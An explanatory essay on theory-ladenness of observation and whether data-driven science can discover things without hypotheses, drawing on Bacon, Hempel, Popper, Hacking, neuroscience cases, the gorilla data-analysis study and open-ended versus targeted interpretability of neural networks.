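# Theory-Ladenness of Observation and the Data-Driven Science Debate

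## What it would mean to discover something without a hypothesis

Theory-ladenness is the dependence of an observation, its description or its use as evidence on theories that the observer already holds. For example, a thermometer reading is evidence of a patient's fever only if certain claims about thermometers are true, even if the nurse has never thought about them. *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this example and describes growing agreement among philosophers that theory and observation cannot be fully separated. Data-driven science is research that looks for patterns in a large data set instead of starting with a hypothesis to test. Some of its advocates have claimed that enough data makes theory unnecessary. Whether theory-ladenness and data-driven science conflict depends on what a person means by discovering something without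 a hypothesis, and people have meant quite different things by it.

### Collecting first, theorising afterwards

The idea that scientists should gather facts and only then draw theories from them is usually associated with Francis Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher who published a new method for the sciences in 1620. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Bacon*, he saw two ways of searching for truth. One jumps from a few particulars to the most general principles and treats those as settled. The other, which he thought nobody had yet tried, proceeds by gradual steps and reaches the most general principles last. In this second method, the investigator draws up tables of cases where a property such as heat is present, where it is absent, and where it varies by degree, then rules out whatever does not vary with it.

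Bacon thought observations should be collected in order to be interpreted, not for their own sake. In *The New Organon*, he compared people who only experiment to ants, which collect and use, and people who only reason to spiders, which make webs out of their own substance. He preferred the bee, which gathers material and then digests it. He likened taking experience as it comes to groping in the dark, when it would be better to light a candle before setting out. He allowed hypotheses, but he objected to leaping to remote generalities and to the habit of defending them.

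Later philosophers attacked a starker version. Hempel, in *Scientific Inquiry*, quotes an earlier author's account of how an ideal mind would do science and calls it the "narrow inductivist conception". Such a mind would record all facts without guessing which ones matter, classify them without any hypothesis about how they are connected, draw generalisations from the classified facts, and finally test those generalisations.

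Hempel thought that an inquiry without a hypothesis could never start, since nobody can record every grain of sand and every passing cloud. Telling the investigator to collect only the *relevant* facts does not help much, because which facts are relevant depends on the hypothesis being tested, not just on the problem. His example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna who wanted to know why childbed fever killed 8.2 per cent of the mothers in one maternity division in 1844 and 2.3 per cent in the division next to it. One conjecture was that a priest on his way to the dying, with an attendant ringing a bell, frightened the patients into illness. To test it, Semmelweis needed to record what happened when the priest took another route. Whether doctors had clean hands became relevant only when he suspected them of carrying infectious matter from the autopsy room. He made medical students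 wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and by 1848 the division's death rate was 1.27 per cent.

This argument is less decisive against somebody who records widely. If the hospital had kept a register of where each doctor spent the morning, a clerk with no opinion about contagion might have noticed the pattern. But somebody would first have had to think the doctors' mornings were worth recording. Karl Popper, the philosopher best known for the view that science advances by scientists trying to refute their conjectures, attacked the same view of discovery on related grounds.

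Hempel belonged to the logical empiricists, a movement of the early and middle twentieth century that tried to explain what gives scientific theories their authority. They cared a great deal about observation, but as a neutral way to test theories, which is consistent with Hempel's criticism of the collector. In their view a theory was a system of sentences, and one tested it by comparing its consequences with sentences reporting what observers had found. These reports could settle a dispute between rival theories only if both sides could accept them, so Hempel proposed that they describe facts anyone could check, such as a pointer standing at a mark on a dial. The wish for neutral observation was also political. Nazi ideologues held that Jews and Aryans think so differently that Einstein's physics was unfit for German students, and the logical empiricists answered that evidence bears on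 a theory in the same way whoever gathers it.

This requires only that facts can be used to test theories, not that theories be derived from collected facts. Hempel could therefore reject the view that science begins by collecting facts without a hypothesis and still treat facts as a neutral test of theories.

### Finding an idea and justifying it

Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, in which people assess it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces the terms to the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, who used them in 1938. Popper argued that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but has no bearing on the logic of science. Hempel's example is the chemist August Kekulé, who thought of the ring structure of benzene when he dozed by the fire and seemed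 to see a snake seize its own tail. The dream was not evidence that benzene is a ring, and it did not need to be, since the tests came afterwards.

A claim of hypothesis-free discovery is primarily about how something was found. Suppose a program searches hospital records and finds an unsuspected link between a drug and a rare illness. Finding the link may not have required a hypothesis, but the link is now a hypothesis itself, and researchers would test it in the ordinary way. Likewise, a test can be strict and impartial even if the idea being tested came from an elaborate theory or a dream.

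Hempel thought that discovery could not be reduced to a routine that takes in data and produces theories. Theories typically use terms, such as "electron", that do not appear in the description of the data, and he could see no mechanical rule that would supply them. A routine can work in simpler cases. If one measures a copper rod at several temperatures, a curve-fitting rule can produce a law relating its length to temperature. But this presupposes that the rod's length depends on temperature alone. The same routine fails for the volume of a gas, because volume also depends on pressure. Researchers in artificial intelligence later ran into a similar limit with BACON, a 1981 program that used rules of thumb to search for regularities in numbers. It recovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun to the time it takes to complete an orbit, but it had no way of determining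 on its own which data were relevant or what form of law to look for.

Observation also differs from data. To observe something, in the traditional sense, is to perceive it, while data are records that a machine can produce by the million without anyone perceiving what they record. The philosophers Jim Bogen and James Woodward further distinguished data from phenomena, the stable regularities that theories try to explain. That lead melts at about 327.5 °C is a phenomenon. Individual readings of melting lead are data, and they scatter because each also reflects the state of the instrument and other conditions in the room. When the physiologist Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres, his data included the effect of his teacher's heavy tread on the stairs outside. A pattern in such data may therefore reveal something about nerves, or it may come from a disturbance like the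 footsteps.

### Three senses of "hypothesis-free"

In *Hypothesis-Free?*, published in The Scientist, a biologist recalls a young colleague who had no use for models because he did "discovery-driven research", which he took to be free of hypotheses and therefore of traditional biology's biases. The older biologist thought there was always a hypothesis, if only an implicit one. A genome-sequencing project may seem to have none, but researchers assume particular evolutionary relationships between genes when they use the sequences. Both biologists have a point, because they mean different things by "hypothesis".

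Research is hypothesis-free in the *weak* sense if nobody predicts a particular result before examining the data. It is hypothesis-free in the *middle* sense if no domain theory, meaning a theory of the object under study, guides the work, though researchers may still rely on general statistical assumptions and theories of the measuring instrument. It is hypothesis-free in the *strong* sense if researchers assume nothing about what to record or what counts as similar. Research that met the strong sense would also meet the other two, but research can meet the weak sense without meeting either of the others.

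A woman sorting a box of unlabelled photographs from a house clearance has no idea what she will find. She puts the pictures into rough order by the cars, hemlines and haircuts, and notices that one man is in every summer picture until about 1960 and in none after it. Her discovery is hypothesis-free in the weak sense, because nobody predicted it, but not in the middle sense, because she used a good deal of knowledge about families and about what people wore when.

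Now suppose she gives the box to a program that has no information about people, clothes or cars. It measures each print's size, average brightness and proportions of colours, then groups prints with similar numbers. One group contains nearly all the pictures from the 1970s, perhaps because film from that decade faded in a distinctive way. The program used no theory of families or fashion, so this is arguably a discovery without a hypothesis in the middle sense. But someone chose to measure brightness rather than, say, the number of faces, and someone decided that prints with similar numbers would count as alike. With other choices, the program would have separated indoor pictures from outdoor ones, or large prints from small ones.

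The strong sense rules out those choices as well. The program must not give colour priority over weight, or weight priority over the order in which the prints came out of the box, and it must not treat any two prints as more alike than any other two. It is hard to see what it could do next. Hempel made much the same point about the classifying stage of the collector's picture. The women in Semmelweis's wards could have been grouped by age, address, diet or marital status, and without some idea of how the facts are connected, he wrote, "analysis and classification are blind".

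Most of the current disagreement is over the middle sense. In *Aspects of theory-ladenness in data-intensive science* (2015), Pietsch grants that an entirely theory-free science is absurd but thinks that critics who stop there miss a real change. He distinguishes theory used to frame a research question from theory about the causal structure of the phenomenon, and argues that some widely used algorithms depend heavily on the first and very little on the second. A medical researcher can ask which of thousands of genetic and environmental factors are associated with a disease without any prior account of how the disease works. This approach works only under certain conditions, including that the data cover every factor that might matter and describe them in suitable categories. Knowing that these conditions hold seems to involve knowing something about the disease, which makes the boundary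 of the middle sense somewhat unclear.

Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that all inference from data to general conclusions needs background assumptions, and that it makes no sense to rank methods as more or less theory-driven. Andrews counts any prior conceptualisation of the thing under study as theory, so deciding to measure the brightness of a photograph would probably qualify. Pietsch uses the word more narrowly, so part of their disagreement is about what "theory" means. The remaining, substantive question is how much people can learn about an object from a method when they have no account of how that object works.

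### Looking inside a neural network

The question has become practical in the study of neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence. A neural network's behaviour comes from a very large collection of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by altering them little by little, over many examples, until the outputs are good. When the trained network processes an input such as a sentence, it turns the words into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which does some simple arithmetic and hands on the results. The numbers computed along the way are the network's *activations*. The activations for each word at each layer form a long list, or vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space of very many dimensions.

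Developers design how a neural network is trained, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding these mechanisms well enough to predict what a network will do or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it better.

Neural networks make it unusually easy to collect data without a hypothesis. A researcher can record every activation a network produces on a given input, exactly and as often as she likes, without outside disturbance. Hempel's objection that one can never gather all the facts therefore loses much of its force, although there is still no end to the inputs one might try. His objection about classification still applies in full, because a few million recorded numbers don't come sorted.

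Researchers want to identify *features* from these numbers. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a text being in French. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly treat a feature as a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted combination of many of the numbers.

Two tools for finding features recur throughout the debate. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a concept that the researcher has named and labelled. For example, she might label texts as French or English and check whether the classifier can tell them apart from the activations alone. A *sparse autoencoder* is an unsupervised method, meaning that it uses no labels. It learns a large dictionary of items as it is trained to reconstruct each activation vector by combining as few of them as possible. Someone then has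 to look at what activates each item and work out what, if anything, it represents.

The tools correspond to two styles of research. In *targeted interpretability*, researchers search a network's internals for a concept, behaviour or mechanism they named in advance, while in *open-ended interpretability* they search without naming a target first. Sharkey and colleagues draw a similar line between "concept-based" work, in which researchers propose concepts and look for the parts of the network that match, and "reverse engineering", in which they break the network into parts and then try to work out what each part does.

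A study by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) shows why open-ended research can be useful. They examined a small neural network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might do such sums with simple carrying, but the network had learned to use a Fourier transform, a mathematical technique that represents quantities as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

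A targeted study of the same network might start from the way people add. The researcher would label each sum by whether it involves a carry, then train a probe to detect the carry in the activations. She would get a clear answer and know beforehand what would count as failure, but neither result would tell her anything about waves. However, if she needs to know whether a network represents one particular thing, such as that the statement it is about to produce is false, an open-ended search may return thousands of items without settling the question.

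The study of the clock-face network was hypothesis-free in the weak sense, at least with regard to the waves. It is more doubtful that it was hypothesis-free in the middle sense, because the researchers knew what task the network performed, and someone who had never heard of Fourier transforms would have found only some puzzling regularities. Open-ended studies also soon come to involve hypotheses. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps, and only the first, breaking the network into parts, comes before any hypothesis about what the parts do. The other two steps are proposing such hypotheses and testing them.

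Which of the three senses a search can satisfy affects the choice between open-ended and targeted studies. If a search can satisfy only the weak sense, open-ended work rests on assumptions about its object just as targeted work does, but those assumptions are less explicit. The choice then depends on which assumptions one would rather make and how easily one can check them. If the middle sense is also achievable, an open-ended search could find concepts that researchers have not yet named, and no amount of probing for named concepts would replace it.

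## Popper's argument that a point of view comes before observation

Popper held that nobody discovers anything without first expecting something. He defended this view for most of his career with two pictures of the mind, a couple of stories, and an argument about similarity. The pictures and stories are better known, but the argument is stronger.

### The bucket and the searchlight

Popper set out the two pictures in "The Bucket and the Searchlight", a 1948 lecture that became an appendix to his book *Objective Knowledge* (1972). In one picture the mind is a bucket. Perceptions enter through the senses and accumulate, and knowledge is either these accumulated perceptions or what remains once the mind has sorted and digested them. On this view errors come from interference, such as guessing too early or wanting a particular result, so an investigator should observe attentively and set her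 opinions aside.

In the other picture the mind is a searchlight. What a person sees depends on where she points the beam as well as on what is there. Popper distinguished a perception, which can happen to someone, from an observation, which a person makes with some question or interest in mind. He thought that every organism has a "horizon of expectations" at every moment, and that most of these expectations are never put into words. People often notice an expectation only when it turns out to be wrong. Someone who stumbles on a step realises that she had been expecting a flat floor.

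Popper took his doctorate in a psychology department, and ter Hark (2009), in *Popper's theory of the searchlight*, traces Popper's idea that a point of view comes before observation to the psychologist Otto Selz. Selz thought that a person working on a problem already has a rough outline of a solution and searches for something to fill it.

The two stories against the bucket theory are in Popper's *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), a 1953 Cambridge lecture that became the first chapter of his book *Conjectures and Refutations*. One is about a man who devoted his life to science by writing down everything he could observe, and left the notebooks to the Royal Society to use as evidence. Popper concluded that "though beetles may profitably be collected, observations may not". In the other, Popper began a lecture to physics students in Vienna in the late 1920s by telling them to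 take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe.

The students could still have written something without a hypothesis, though. Most people given that order would put down the weather, the lecturer's clothes or a crack in the ceiling. The story shows that the word "observe" does not settle what to write, so the choice has to come from the observer's own habits and interests. Popper sometimes claimed only this much. In the Cambridge lecture, he listed what observation needs quite loosely: a chosen object, a task, an interest, a point of view, a problem. But in a later talk, which Taking Children Seriously's *Karl Popper on the growth of knowledge* (1996) quotes at length, he tried the same experiment on his audience and concluded that an observer must have in mind a definite question that observation might decide. The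 story does not support this much stronger claim.

Popper's remark about beetles makes a serious point. A beetle in a drawer keeps properties that the collector never thought about, so a biologist a century later can measure its legs or extract its DNA. A notebook contains only what the writer noticed and thought worth writing down, which makes it less useful to later scientists. This argument applies less well to photographs, sound recordings and blood samples, which also keep details that nobody noticed at the time, although someone still had to choose what to photograph, record or sample.

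### Why repetition needs a point of view

The argument about similarity started as a criticism of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Hume held that no number of past cases can prove anything about the next one, and Popper agreed. Hume then asked why people expect the next case to be like the others anyway, and answered that repetition gives them the habit. Popper thought this answer was impossible on purely logical grounds. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

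1. On Hume's account, a person or animal comes to expect one kind of event after another because it has met the two together many times.
2. No event recurs exactly. What recurs is something similar to what happened before.
3. Any two events are similar in some respects and different in others, so they count as a repetition only from a point of view that picks out the respects that matter.
4. A repetition can affect a learner only if the events are similar from that learner's own point of view.
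5. So the learner must have a point of view before any repetition can have an effect, and this point of view cannot itself have come from repetition.

Earlier repetitions cannot explain where the point of view came from, because the learner must have taken those events as similar too, which raises the same question about them.

Popper's example comes from a 1933 report in a German journal of dog research. The experimenter held a lighted cigarette near some puppies' noses. They sniffed it once and ran off. A few days later, they jumped away and sneezed at the mere sight of a cigarette or a roll of white paper. A person sees a paper roll and a lighted cigarette as very different things, but the puppies reacted to one as a repetition of the other. Popper also pointed out that one sniff had been enough, which is hard to reconcile with the view that expectations build up slowly through habit.

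Popper did not really need the claim that nothing recurs exactly. The letter *e* is identical every time it appears in a text file, but only because people decided that marks of many shapes should all count as *e*. A learner that applied its experience only to exact repeats would also know nothing about new cases, which are the ones it needs to know about.

The claim that things are similar only from a point of view is more controversial. Two lumps of gold have the same density and melting point whether or not anybody cares, and it seems odd to say that this similarity depends on us. A Popperian can accept this. The lumps also differ in shape, weight, price and distance from the window, and these differences are just as real. A learner has to respond to some real similarities and ignore others, and nothing in the lumps determines which. Popper's remark that what seems to him a repetition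 may not seem like one to a spider requires only that learners select similarities in this way.

A bigger difficulty is how much Popper included in the phrase "point of view". He glossed it as a system of expectations, anticipations, assumptions or interests, and he quoted a psychologist's remark that a hungry animal divides its surroundings into edible and inedible things. Hunger makes the animal sort things this way, but it is not a theory, because it cannot be true or false. Popper went further in *Objective Knowledge* and wrote that sense organs incorporate the equivalent of primitive theories, which nobody has examined critically. If we use the word this way, a dog has theories because of how its nose works, and "theory" no longer means something that the dog holds. The argument shows that something in the learner comes before repetition, but not that it is a theory in the sense relevant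 to whether science needs theories.

The conclusion also concerns only where a learner starts. A new birdwatcher may hear only that some songs are higher or longer than others. After a few hundred mornings she recognises a chaffinch's song, and from then on "chaffinch" is one of the categories she uses to sort what she hears. She acquired that point of view through repetition, with the help of a cruder one she already had.

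### The hen, the egg and the induction machine

Popper compared the question of whether the hypothesis or the observation comes first to the question of the hen and the egg. "An earlier kind of egg" came before the hen, and an earlier kind of hypothesis came before the observation. He accepted that any given hypothesis follows the observations it is meant to explain, but argued that those observations needed explaining only because they did not fit older expectations.

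This looks like an infinite regress, but Popper thought that it stops at expectations that organisms are born with. A newborn baby unconsciously "expects" to be fed, in the sense that it is set up to respond to being fed. This expectation can be wrong, since the baby may be abandoned. Popper used this possibility of error to distinguish his view from that of Immanuel Kant, who had argued that the mind brings certain laws to experience and that these laws must hold. Popper agreed that people bring laws to experience, but thought that the laws often turn out to be false.

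In passages that Taking Children Seriously quotes, Popper explained inborn expectations by natural selection. Organisms vary in what they expect, and those whose expectations are badly wrong tend to die. The expectations come first, and the environment only eliminates some of them. A defender of Hume might say instead that the species learned them through long repetition, and Popper conceded that the result often looks as if it had been learned that way. That concession seems fair, and it means we can learn something about the world from the inborn expectations that survived in it.

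Popper perhaps conceded more than he intended by comparing hypotheses with eggs. Tracing the ancestors of hens eventually leads to things that nobody would call an egg, just as tracing the ancestors of a hypothesis leads to a baby's readiness to suck, which is hard to call a hypothesis.

Popper then considered an apparent counterexample, a machine that learns by repetition. Placed in a simple world where coloured counters arrive one after another, it would learn the laws that govern their order. Popper had no doubt that people could build such a machine, but its builders would have to decide what its world consists of, which things count as alike and what kind of law it can find. By making these decisions, they would have solved the problem of similarity for the machine.

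In a small version of this machine, the counters are red or blue, and the machine predicts each counter from the colours of the previous two. Either red or blue may follow each of the four possible pairs, so the machine can consider 2⁴ = 16 laws. If the sequence repeats red, red, blue, the machine soon learns that blue follows two reds and that red follows a mixed pair in either order. This eliminates fourteen laws. The remaining two differ only over what follows two blues. Two blues never come together in this sequence, so continuing it will not decide between them.

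Now give the machine four reds, then a blue, then four reds, and so on. The pattern is just as regular, but two reds are sometimes followed by red and sometimes by blue, so none of the sixteen laws fits. If the order depends on which counters have chipped edges, the machine will not find that either, since it does not register chips. (Theorems about learning have since made this point exact.)

The machine is a good argument against the bucket theory but a weak one against data-driven science. Its builders did not know which of the sixteen laws would hold, so the answer could surprise them. They also needed no theory of why the counters arrive in that order, and the same machine could look for the same kinds of law in a record of wet and dry days. They had to assume that the two previous items are enough to predict the next, and somebody had to choose to record wet and dry days rather than,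 say, air pressure. Whether these choices amount to a theory of the weather is partly a matter of degree.

### Observations that came before any theory of them

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that some observations come before any theory of what is observed. He accepted that experimenters need some ideas about nature and their apparatus, and thought nobody seriously disputed this. But he rejected the view that an experiment is worth doing only if it tests a theory about the phenomenon under study. Popper had come close to that view in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, where he wrote that the theorist puts definite questions to the experimenter, who tries to answer only those questions.

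One of Hacking's cases is a crystal from Iceland that makes print look double, which the Danish scholar Erasmus Bartholin described in 1669. Light that enters the crystal splits into two rays, and only one of them obeys the ordinary law of refraction. Nobody could explain this properly until the nineteenth century. A Popperian can answer this case fairly easily, because Bartholin knew the ordinary law and one of the rays broke it. Popper never said that people must predict what they find, and he thought that disappointed expectations were the usual source of new problems. However, a child who has never heard of refraction would also be startled to see the print double, and the expectation behind her surprise would not be about optics.

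In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel was looking at the sun through coloured glasses and noticed that some let through a good deal of heat but little light, while others did the reverse. He then placed thermometers in the spectrum cast by a prism and found the strongest heating beyond the red end, where no light was visible. A Popperian would say that Herschel must have expected a glass that dims the light to dim the heat as well, or he would not have found the difference remarkable. This is plausible, but there seems to be no evidence for it except that he did find it remarkable. Popper's account fits what came next much better. Herschel guessed, correctly, that the heat came from light that the eye cannot see, tested the idea, and later persuaded himself that it was wrong.

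In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw that tiny particles from pollen grains jiggled continuously in water. He suspected that the motion was connected with life, so he tried powdered glass and rock, which jiggled too. The motion had no accepted explanation for nearly eighty years, until Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin showed that water molecules were knocking the particles about. Popperians can cite Brown's test, which is a textbook refutation of the living-matter idea, and can also say that he expected specks in still water to come to rest. But his experiments only ruled out a possible cause, and the observation was secure long before anyone had a good theory of it.

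Hacking also used the example of Caroline Herschel, William's sister, who discovered eight comets between 1786 and 1797. She swept the sky with a telescope her brother had built for her and could pick out a comet when she saw one. Hacking argued that observing is a skill people get good at rather than the application of a theory. The case is consistent with both his view and Popper's. Herschel had a definite task, since she was looking for comets and knew roughly what they look like, but she also had a great deal of practice and could have done just as well with a mistaken theory of what comets are.

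It is a little worrying how easily a Popperian can find a prior expectation in each of these cases. In the Cambridge lecture, Popper recalled describing a child to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had never seen the child, but he immediately explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that it was presumably now thousand-and-one-fold. He complained that a theory that can interpret every conceivable case gains no support from any of them. Popper's own view has the same problem if its defenders attribute an unconscious expectation to every surprised observer and an interest to every other observer, because then no case in the history of science could count against it.

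Popper would probably have answered that his claim is a matter of logic, not a generalisation about scientists. This is a reasonable defence of the similarity argument, which does not rest on historical cases. But if the claim is a matter of logic, historical cases cannot support it either. Any claim that goes beyond the similarity argument, such as the claim that every observer must have a definite question in mind, needs separate evidence.

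### The edge of the slide

The finding that won David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel a share of the 1981 Nobel Prize is often given as an example of discovery without a hypothesis. In 1958 they were working in Stephen Kuffler's laboratory. Kuffler had shown that certain cells in the retina respond to a small spot of light in the middle of a patch, while light in the surrounding ring has the opposite effect. Hubel (1981) recalls in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* that they simply planned to extend this work to the brain, by recording from single cells in a cat's visual cortex and using small spots of light to map what each cell responded to.

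For about a month, Hubel and Wiesel could not get the cells to respond to spots. Then one day they made an especially stable recording, which lasted nine hours. They got nowhere for the first three or four hours, and after that they got only vague and inconsistent responses. They were sliding a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the apparatus when the cell, which they were listening to over a loudspeaker, "went off like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the line was within a narrow range of angles. According to Nautilus' *The Accident That Led to Machines That Can See*, the cell did not respond when they first put the slide back in, and Wiesel recalled that they had the idea of changing the orientation of the edge.

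Scientific American's *Remembering David Hubel* (2013) reports that Hubel later called his work with Wiesel a "massive fishing trip" and added that lacking a hypothesis need not stop anyone from catching big fish. The New York Academy of Sciences' *The Story of a 25 Year Collaboration* reports that Wiesel also said they began without a hypothesis and had set out to use the new microelectrode. In his Nobel lecture, Hubel stressed that they had been free of any idea of what these cells might be doing in an animal's daily life.

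A Popperian would say that Hubel and Wiesel had plenty of ideas. They expected cells in the cortex to respond to particular patches of the visual field, as cells in the retina do, and they expected spots to be a good way of finding these patches. They also thought it inconceivable that information would enter the cortex and leave it unchanged. The burst of firing was striking because it came after hours of near silence, in which dot after dot had failed to produce the response they expected. They then behaved just as Popper thought scientists should. They guessed that the edge of the glass slide was responsible, tried it at different angles, and spent months making sure that the effect was not an optical artefact. They were reassured when they recorded several cells in a row, on a single pass of the electrode, that preferred different angles.

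All this is true, but Hubel and Wiesel's expectation did not lead them to what they found. They were testing whether the cell responded to dots, and they found that it responded to lines. Arguably the searchlight was pointing the wrong way, and they were lucky that their equipment cast a shadow. A machine that flashed random patterns at the cat and recorded what preceded each burst of firing might have found the response to lines sooner, since its patterns would not have depended on their expectation about dots. Somebody would still have had to choose the patterns and decide to record the firing.

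Another episode from the same months is better evidence for Popper. The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle, who had discovered that cells in the part of the cortex that deals with touch are arranged in columns, visited Hubel and Wiesel while they were recording from three cells at once. They could hear the cells' responses over a loudspeaker, and all three cells preferred the same angle. Neither he nor they realised this implied that neighbouring cells in the visual cortex are also arranged in columns, each sharing a preferred angle.

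Mountcastle's work raises the question of whether an observer needs a theory in advance or something less. Haueis (2016), in *The life of the cortical column*, argues that Mountcastle's early observations were "concept-laden" but not theory-laden. Mountcastle had noticed, from a list of his recordings, that cells above and below one another seemed to respond to the same kind of touch. He used the concept of a column to decide to insert the electrode at a right angle to the surface of the cortex, because only then would it pass through one column from top to bottom. But he had no theory of what columns were for, and was not testing any claim about causes.

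A Popperian might answer that researchers who use a concept to decide where to put the electrode, and what they should hear there, already have an expectation that can fail. In later work with the anatomist Tom Powell, Mountcastle used the concept to predict which regions of a monkey's cortex would give uniform responses and which would give mixed ones, and the results agreed. Haueis's distinction is still worth keeping, because researchers can name a pattern and know where to look for it without being able to explain why it is there.

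### What the argument rules out

The similarity argument rules out hypothesis-free discovery in the strong sense, where researchers assume nothing about what to record or what counts as similar. Any way round it still involves some person or evolved organism treating certain things as alike. A larger data set does not help, because the question of what counts as similar arises for every item in it.

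Popper's argument does not rule out theory-free observation in the weak sense, in which nobody predicts a particular result. Hubel and Wiesel did not predict that the cells would respond to lines, and the builders of the machine did not predict which of the sixteen laws would hold. Popper accepted that surprises happen and thought them important.

The middle sense, in which no theory of the object under study guides the work, is harder to judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that all observation is selective and theory-laden. If so, the middle sense is impossible, but his argument establishes only that observation is selective. Sorting the box of photographs by brightness and colour required a point of view, since the program treated prints with similar numbers as alike, but it required no theory of families or fashion. To rule out the middle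 sense, one would have to show that such choices always bring in a theory of the object, perhaps through the instruments or the language used to describe what is seen. N. R. Hanson and Thomas Kuhn later argued roughly this.

Popper thought the expectation of finding regularities was among the most important that people are born with. He held that it comes logically before all observation, and that it can fail, since an animal put in chaotic enough surroundings would find no regularities and die. But it is a very weak expectation. In the same lecture he wrote that the more a theory forbids, the better it is, and the expectation that there is some regularity somewhere forbids only complete chaos. Semmelweis's suspicion that doctors were carrying something on their hands forbade more, because it would have been in doubt if deaths had not dropped once the doctors washed.

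A Popperian may insist that a hypothesis always comes first, while a geneticist comparing thousands of genes with a disease says she has none. Both may be right, because she expects some of the genes to be associated with the disease but has no idea which. Knowing that she was born with expectations doesn't help anyone decide whether to fund her study. A funder should ask which genes she is measuring, what she has left out, and what she will count as the same disease. Popper's argument implies that these questions have answers, even if she has never thought about them.

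## How theory shapes what is seen, said and measured

Popper's argument leaves open whether observers need a theory of the thing they observe. Philosophers usually credit four writers with the claim that theory shapes observation itself. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, argued this about laboratory measurement in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Norwood Russell Hanson, an American philosopher, wrote in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that seeing is a "theory-laden" undertaking, and Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend developed related views around the same time.

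People debating theory-ladenness were often talking about different things. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish child. She looks closely at the skin and ignores the shoes. She may see a distinct rash where the father sees a flushed face. She writes down "measles", although she could have written "red spots". She takes the child's temperature with a thermometer, which she trusts because of what other people have worked out about heat. So theory could affect what she attends to, what she perceives, how she describes it, and the instrument that produces her data. The evidence for some of these four routes is much better than for others, and mistakes that enter by different routes need different remedies.

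### What people attend to

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn uses a stone swinging on a string to show how theory directs attention. Aristotle's followers thought that heavy bodies move by their own nature towards the centre of the earth, so to them the stone was falling with difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the case, an Aristotelian would have measured the stone's weight, the height to which it had been raised and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo, who thought of the swing as part of a circular motion, measured the radius, the angle and the time per swing. This is a thought experiment, since there are no records of Aristotelians experimenting with pendulums, but it is plausible. The two physicists could have agreed on every number, but the Aristotelian would not have recorded the time per swing.

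Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether a hypothesis could distract a data analyst. They took the idea from a well-known psychology experiment, in which people counting basketball passes in a film clip often fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. They made up a data set and told students that it gave the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on a particular day, with men and women in separate files. Plotting steps against body mass index would show a picture of a waving gorilla. They asked one group to consider three hypotheses: that men and women differ in their average number of steps, that women who take more steps have a lower body mass index, and that men who take more steps have a higher one. They also asked this group whether it could conclude anything else. They asked the other group only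 what it concluded from the data.

Yanai and Lercher reported that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to discover the gorilla. That figure is an odds ratio (4.8, with p = 0.034 and 33 students), which makes the effect sound larger than it was. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX* gives the counts. Of the 19 students with hypotheses, 5 found the gorilla (26 per cent), and of the 14 without, 9 found it (64 per cent), which is about two and a half times the rate. The statisticians Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, who wrote the analysis, calculated that the results were about six times as probable if hypotheses make students miss the gorilla as if hypotheses make no difference. When they allowed for an effect in either direction, this fell to about three times. They thought the claim plausible and the evidence modest, which seems right.

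It is also unclear what distracted the students. They could check all three hypotheses by calculating averages and correlations, without plotting the data. A different hypothesis, such as that the relationship between steps and body mass follows a curve, would have led many of them to make a plot and see the gorilla. The study may show only that people tend not to plot data when they can finish the task without doing so.

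Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) made a more fundamental objection in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, arguing that hypothesis-free exploration is impossible. Even a hunch about what might be interesting is a "proto-hypothesis", and so is the choice of a statistical tool. A fishing expedition needs a net, and its mesh size determines which fish it catches. They also thought the gorilla a poor stand-in for a discovery, because everybody recognises a gorilla, whereas nobody yet knows how to recognise a new scientific discovery. They considered a gorilla in health data about as relevant as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist. They mentioned a study in which 83 per cent of expert radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a gorilla inserted into the scans, although it was 48 times the size of a nodule. They presumed that the radiologists would have found it if asked to look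 for something unusual.

In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher replied that their critics had stretched the word "hypothesis" to cover all thinking. They said that scientists use it for an idea they set out to test, that nobody disputes an analyst's need for background knowledge, and that the gorilla in their dataset was there only to show whether students had plotted the data. This is a good reply to only part of the criticism. Yanai and Lercher were defending exploration that is hypothesis-free in what this report calls the weak sense, where nobody predicts a result, while Felin and colleagues were attacking the strong sense, where nobody assumes anything about what matters.

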